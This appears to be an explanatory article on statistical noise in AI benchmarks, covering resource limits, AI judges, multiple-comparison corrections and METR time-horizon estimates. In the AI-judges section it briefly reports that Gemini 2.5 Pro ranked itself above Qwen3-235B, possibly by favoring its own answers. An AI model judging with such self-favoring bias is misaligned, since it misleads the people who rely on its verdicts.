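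Some of the extra resources only prevented crashes. Between the recommended allocation and three times that amount, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the success rate changed no more than chance would explain. Above three times, the test became easier because the agent could use approaches that needed more memory, and its success rate rose by almost 4 points. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, five times the baseline memory added only 1.5 points.

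Anthropic advises skepticism about leads below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups. That threshold is too low for Terminal-Bench, which has fewer than 100 tasks, so a single run scoring near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Anthropic puts ordinary confidence intervals at 1 to 2 points, but intervals that narrow probably come from treating repeated attempts at the same tasks as independent, which leaves out data noise.

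Terminal-Bench's developers later adopted Anthropic's method. For version 4.0, they set resource limits high enough not to affect scores and gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which reduced timeouts and errors. They also added a new numbering system that shows when a change to the benchmark requires evaluators to rerun their models.

#### AI judges

Some tests have no answer key, so evaluators ask another language model to judge the answers. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the same 5,000 pairs of answers ten times at temperature 0. The pairs came from Arena-Hard, a test with 500 prompts. Two runs disagreed on about 5% of the verdicts. Across four judges and two tests, the disagreement rate ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%.

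Most of these reversals averaged out, and Gemini ranked the same models in its top three and top five on every run. Even so, 6 of the 9 gaps between neighboring models in the ranking were too small to be reliable, mainly because of data noise. Removing all randomness from the judge would not have reduced that number.

Replacing the judge had a larger effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked about 8 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the only judge to rank itself above Qwen3-235B. Ayyagari notes that this is consistent with a judge favoring its own answers but could also reflect how judges treat answers that were cut short.

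### What does an ordinary error bar cover?

| Source of variation | Standard error across questions | Spread across repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Which questions are in the test | Covered | Not covered |
| Randomness in the model's answers | Covered | Covered |
| Randomness in a judge's verdicts | Covered | Covered if the judge also runs again |
| Training seed | Not covered | Not covered |
| Prompt, scaffold, hardware or choice of judge | Not covered | Not covered |

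The choices in the last two rows stay the same for every question and every run, so the results don't show how much they matter. Testing two models under identical conditions removes only the part of the effect that both models share. On one Terminal-Bench task, some models start by installing a large set of software packages and run out of memory under strict limits. Others write the necessary mathematics from scratch and can finish. Strict limits therefore favor the second group, even though every model gets the same machine. To find out whether a lead depends on such a choice, evaluators have to vary it and test both models again.

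## What goes wrong when AI progress is read from small gaps?

New models often make news by taking first place on a benchmark, but a top score is partly luck, because the leading model is more likely than the others to have been given questions that suited it. Suppose ten models each have a true score of 80% and each takes a separate test of 198 questions. Each score has a standard error of 2.8 points. The largest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the leader would score about 84%. The last-place model would score about 76%, and the gap between them would be almost 9 points before rounding.

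The leader's advantage is smaller when all ten models answer the same questions, because they share much of the luck. If r is the correlation between the models' scores across questions, the leader's expected lead over the average model is:

expected lead from luck = 1.54 × standard error × √(1 − r)

With a correlation of 0.5, the lead is about 3 points. The multiplier grows with the number of candidates and reaches 2.5 for 100. If a team tests 100 equally good versions of one model on the same 198 questions and publishes only the best result, it will overstate the model's score by about 2.5 points, even if the correlation is as high as 0.88.

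Luck also hides real differences. If one of the ten models is truly 2 points better than the rest, it will finish first only about a quarter of the time if the models' errors are independent, and about a third of the time if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

### Correcting for many comparisons

A ranking of nine models contains 36 pairs. If all nine were equally good and a reader tested every pair at the usual 5% level, about two pairs would differ significantly by luck alone. Holm's method is a standard correction for this. It sorts the pairs by p-value, the probability that equally good models would show a gap at least as large as the observed one. It then multiplies the smallest p-value by 36, the next by 35 and so on, raising any adjusted value that falls below the previous one to match it. A gap is significant if its adjusted value is below 0.05.

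*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) introduces a free software library that makes such corrections and applies it to published scores for nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant after correction: GPT-3.5 Turbo over Llama 3 8B (1.3 points), Llama 3 70B over Nemotron-4 340B (1.0) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet over GPT-4o (0.8). All three would have counted as significant without the correction, which raised their p-values from about 0.02 to 0.03 to an adjusted value of 0.065. The other five gaps, which ranged from 1.5 to 6.2 points, remained significant.

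Chandrahas points out that three is an upper limit. Only the average scores were public, so the analysis treated the models as if they had answered different questions. A paired comparison would be more sensitive. A correlation of only 0.2 between the models' answers, lower than for any of Miller's invented models, would make all three gaps significant. The example demonstrates the method well but is weak evidence that these models were tied.

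### How METR estimates a time horizon

The best-known chart of AI progress shows METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-4's is about 4 minutes. A time horizon is not how long a model can work by itself, since models usually finish tasks much faster than people do.

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, evaluators first estimate how long a human expert would need for each task. They then fit a curve to each model's successes and failures. For a task that takes a person time t, the curve is:

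chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon, the task length t at which the chance of success is one half. The parameter β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of h and β that best match the results.

The estimate is most reliable when the suite has many tasks both shorter and longer than a model's horizon. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks lasting at least 8 hours from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for recent models. But the best models improved quickly, and their horizons soon approached the length of the longest tasks in the new suite too. The table shows METR's estimates for three Anthropic models. The last column converts the width of each interval into months of progress, assuming that horizons double every four months.

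| Model | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Width of interval in months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older suite) | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | 15 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 8.5 h to 55 h | 11 |

Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR calls measurements above that length unreliable.

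Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its estimated horizon is 2.5 times as long. If horizons doubled every four months, it would be about 1.5 times as long. The intervals around the two estimates are too wide to show that progress accelerated sharply, though someone who compared only the estimates might conclude that it had.

Thomas Kwa of METR, one of the original study's main authors, has warned against such readings. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), he wrote that he had no idea whether the true time horizon for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Errors in comparisons between models are somewhat smaller, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, but Kwa still sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

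### How a few tasks move the estimate

In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), another METR note, Alexander Barry measured how much the results depend on particular tasks and assumptions. When he left out METR's public tasks, about 15% of the suite, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min. Almost all the drop came from RE-Bench, a group of five AI research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can matter.

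Failures on easy tasks can also raise a model's estimated time horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When Barry changed those failures to successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The formula uses the same two numbers to describe performance on short and long tasks, so failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length.

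As on other benchmarks, running a model on the same tasks many times is a poor substitute for adding new tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for 83% of model-task pairs, repeated attempts either all succeeded or all failed. If the attempts had been independent, with the success probabilities implied by the fitted curve, the share would have been about 60%.

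The human times are also uncertain. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times from people and relied on expert judgment. Barry calculates that 80% of such judgments are within a factor of four of the true time. The longest recorded times are especially likely to be overestimates, for the same reason that the top score in a ranking is likely to be too high. Correcting for this might shorten the horizons of the best models by about 30%, although Barry could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

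METR's published intervals do not include uncertainty about human times, but they are so wide that Barry's reasonable alternatives generally fell within them. Readers were wrong to ignore the intervals, which fairly indicated how uncertain the estimates were.

Adding more tasks of the same kind would not address every criticism of benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the figure from Google's. If the comparison is sound, the main problem is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work.

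### Why the trend is firmer than its points

METR's chart covers such a wide range of abilities that a large error in a single estimate only modestly changes the rate of growth. The estimated horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time was 5.5 months. If it was 66 hours, the doubling time was 3.5 months. Growth is exponential and rapid in all three cases, and a trend fitted to many models depends less on any single estimate.

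Kwa makes the same argument about the early models, saying that whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or 3 seconds barely changes the slope of the long-run trend. He put that trend, which includes the slower early years, at one doubling every six to seven months.

A reanalysis from late November 2026 supports this defense. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times are less sensitive to such an error because halving every recorded time, for example, also halves every horizon and leaves the growth from one model to the next unchanged.

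An error that grows with task length would change the trend. For example, METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger professionals. Their fast times would make the longest tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and growth would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR. Kwa reports a colleague's related worry that most of the longer tasks have no human times, so a consistent error in the estimated times could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

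Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on the chart mean equal progress. They reanalyzed results from 26 AI models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for the models. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Their method substantially changed the estimates for several models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's 95% intervals.

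They do not dispute the exponential growth, which their statistical model neither assumes nor tests. They also estimated each AI model's general ability on the tasks, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these ability scores almost exactly matched METR's original horizons. So the rise in METR's chart seems to reflect a real rise in ability on these tasks, even if "hours" is a misleading unit for part of it.

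A firm trend in past progress can still leave forecasts uncertain. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four statistical models to METR's data. They matched the data about equally well and agreed about past progress, but their forecasts differed greatly. Kwa notes that in one prominent forecast, changing a single assumption about how growth speeds up can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

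METR updated its time horizon chart on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that these time horizons double about every 3.6 months.

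The longer tasks let METR measure stronger models, but how long they take humans is still estimated, so that uncertainty remains. The new doubling time is only 10% shorter than the four months usually quoted for the earlier chart, and the choice of analysis alone can shift the figure by nearly that much. The new figure is consistent with continued rapid growth, but it is weak evidence that growth has sped up.

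### Dismissing real progress as noise

Readers can also be too skeptical. Suppose six successive models score 70%, 72%, 74%, 76%, 78% and 80% on the same 500 questions. With typical disagreement between models, none of the 2-point gains is statistically significant. A skeptic who compares each model only with the one before it would report no clear progress five times in a row. But the last model is 10 points ahead of the first, a gap of 3.7 standard errors even without a paired comparison.

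Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, avoided this mistake when she read the Opus 4.6 result. In January 2026 she had predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The 12-hour estimate came only a month later. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) did not take that number literally, because its interval was wide and there were too few long tasks, and she looked at the individual results instead. The suite had 19 software tasks that would take people more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and 4 reliably.

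Nineteen tasks is a small sample, but the result is strong enough to support a broad conclusion. The Wilson interval for 14 out of 19 is 51% to 88%, so the model could probably solve at least half of such tasks some of the time. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. Cotra concluded that her forecast had been much too low and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

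The November reports of tasks lasting a working week, or about 40 hours, suggest that she was right to raise her guess, although 40 hours is well below her new one. The figures are only roughly comparable because METR had changed its tasks.

Some gaps are too large for sampling noise to plausibly explain. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark that gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on this benchmark, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

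With the index's 240 projects, the standard error of that 20-point gap is about 4 points without pairing, and the 95% interval runs from 12 to 28 points. The gap is nearly five standard errors, so it would remain significant after a correction for dozens of comparisons. A gap this large would have been significant with only 40 projects, so a reader would be wrong to attribute the whole gap to a small sample. Differences in scaffolds could still explain part of it, since they have moved scores on other benchmarks by more than 10 points.

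### When one success is enough

When the aim is to solve one particular open problem, as in Wang's example, a single correct proof is enough to show that an AI system could produce it. But a single success is weak evidence of how often the system succeeds. It may have solved the only problem it tried, or one of 500. Even if it succeeded in its only attempt, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 16% to 99% under the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues used. To estimate a rate, a reader needs to know how many problems the system tried and how its developers chose them.

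Small samples also make failures hard to interpret. In one of METR's new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. If the models had produced 10 designs, the true share of useful ones could still be as high as 28%. With 100 designs, the upper limit would be about 4%.

Claims of high reliability require the most data. A model with a 12-hour time horizon fails half of 12-hour tasks, and many jobs are worth automating only if the model almost never fails. Kwa estimates that measuring a time horizon at 99% reliability would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, more than METR's whole suite contained before the November update. Far fewer than 1% of those tasks could be faulty for the measurement to work. If errors in the tasks made 2% of them impossible to pass, even a perfect model would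 score only 98%, and its measured horizon at 99% reliability would be zero.
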